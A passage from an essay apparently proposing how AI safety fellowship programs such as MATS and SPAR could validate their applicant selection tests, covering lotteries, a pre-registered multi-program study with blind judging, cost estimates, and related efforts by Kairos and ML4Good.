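The loss in performance from a lottery is also easy to estimate. Suppose that selectors' scores correlate 0.3 with performance, and that MATS fills 80 places with the top-scoring applicants and the other 46 by lottery from the next 92. The cohort's average performance would fall by about 0.01 standard deviations. Even if the correlation were 0.6, it would fall by only about 0.02. Mentors might still object to losing someone they wanted, so the lottery should include only applicants whom a mentor would be equally happy to take.

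Some commenters found it unfair that a strong applicant could lose a place by chance. Others replied that the ranking of borderline applicants is already mostly noise, and that announcing a lottery at least makes the randomness public. One suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified for the draw.

A lottery among applicants with similar scores reveals little about whether the selection test works. A program could instead fill a few places at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard, and see whether the high scorers among them do better. At a few people per cohort, collecting a useful sample would take years, so it is easier to record a test's scores without using them for selection.

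### A feasible study

The study would begin with a public, dated plan that defines the outcomes and the analysis. One commenter pointed out that MATS could run a retrospective study today and release it only if the results were favourable. Publishing a plan in advance would make such selective release much harder to hide.

Even an outcome as simple as where people work needs a precise definition. In MATS's alumni survey, 94% of respondents from one cohort were counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier laboratory. Unless nearly everyone had two jobs, the categories overlap or someone coded the answers wrongly. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications as a secondary one. A study validating a test of competence should give more weight to the quality of people's work than to either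 of these.

Every applicant would then take the test, and someone outside the selection team would withhold the scores until the outcomes were known. The programs could keep selecting on their established criteria. This would still narrow the range of scores among fellows, but less than selecting on the test itself. MATS's new reasoning test would be a good candidate, since nobody knows yet whether it deserves any weight.

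Several programs would need to take part. In principle, four cohorts of 60 would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2, but the evaluator should calculate the correlation within each program and then combine the results. Otherwise, a prestigious program whose fellows have both high scores and good job offers could create a correlation that doesn't exist within any program. SPAR would add the most people, since it received 6,000 applications in its latest round and expected to accept more than 500.

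Kairos has shown a cheap way to find out what happened to thousands of people. To count the participants who had moved into AI safety jobs, it had an AI agent search for them and then checked each result by hand. The same search would work for rejected applicants. It would miss people with confidential jobs or no public profile, so the evaluator should also survey a random sample. A commenter proposed paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now, which would cost $20,000 for 400 people.

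Judges would then assess one piece of work from each of about 400 people, sampled from across the range of scores and including accepted and rejected applicants. They would not see the author's name, score or admission result. Some judges will recognise well-known papers, so they should say when they do.

Four judges would mark each piece, two who think a disputed approach such as RLHF helps and two who think it does harm. The evaluator would report the two camps' results separately. A test that predicts good marks from both camps would be useful whichever camp is right. If it predicts good marks from only one, the results would show where the disagreement matters. At half an hour per piece, the judging would take 800 hours, which would cost $80,000 at $100 an hour. That is less than 0.2% of the $50 million that Coefficient Giving granted Kairos in 2026. Finding the judges may be harder than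 paying them, though MATS recruited 12 advisors from different parts of the field by inviting about 30.

Finally, the evaluator would fix the scoring formula and use it to predict the outcomes of a new cohort. MATS could try a small version of this now, without collecting new data. It recorded the same kinds of application data for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, so it could test how well the weights that best fit mentor ratings in 8.0 predict those in 9.0. With 55 fellows, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.37 or more. It would share all the weaknesses of mentor ratings.

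### What has started

Apart from MATS's own analysis, no study under way clearly fits this description. In it, MATS recommends tracking returning applicants by their earlier cohort and result. There were 569 of them in summer 2026, but MATS notes that the application form recorded only whether they had applied before. Returning applicants would also be a skewed sample of the people MATS has rejected, because anyone who found a good safety job in the meantime had less reason to apply again.

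Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants that could make a larger study possible. Kairos was piloting it with several organisations in 2026. Kairos' job advertisement *Contract Software Engineer* lists MATS, BlueDot and Constellation among the organisations the database is meant to serve, and describes importing their existing records with controls on who can see them. People will be able to view their own profiles and opt out at any time.

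Kairos hopes the database will eventually help track the impact of training programs, but it has announced no plan to validate selection tests. Talent Commons is mainly meant to help organisations find people to hire, which complicates validation. If employers can see that an applicant scored well on a test, the score may predict who gets hired only because employers acted on it. Test scores should therefore stay out of the profiles until the tests have been validated.

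ML4Good wasn't included in the audit but has responded to it fastest. It published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. By its own account, the assessment gives the response rate of its alumni survey, an estimate for people who didn't respond, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats. ML4Good chose its measures of success before the survey, though not before the courses ran. It has no comparison group yet but aims to add one for its next cohort.
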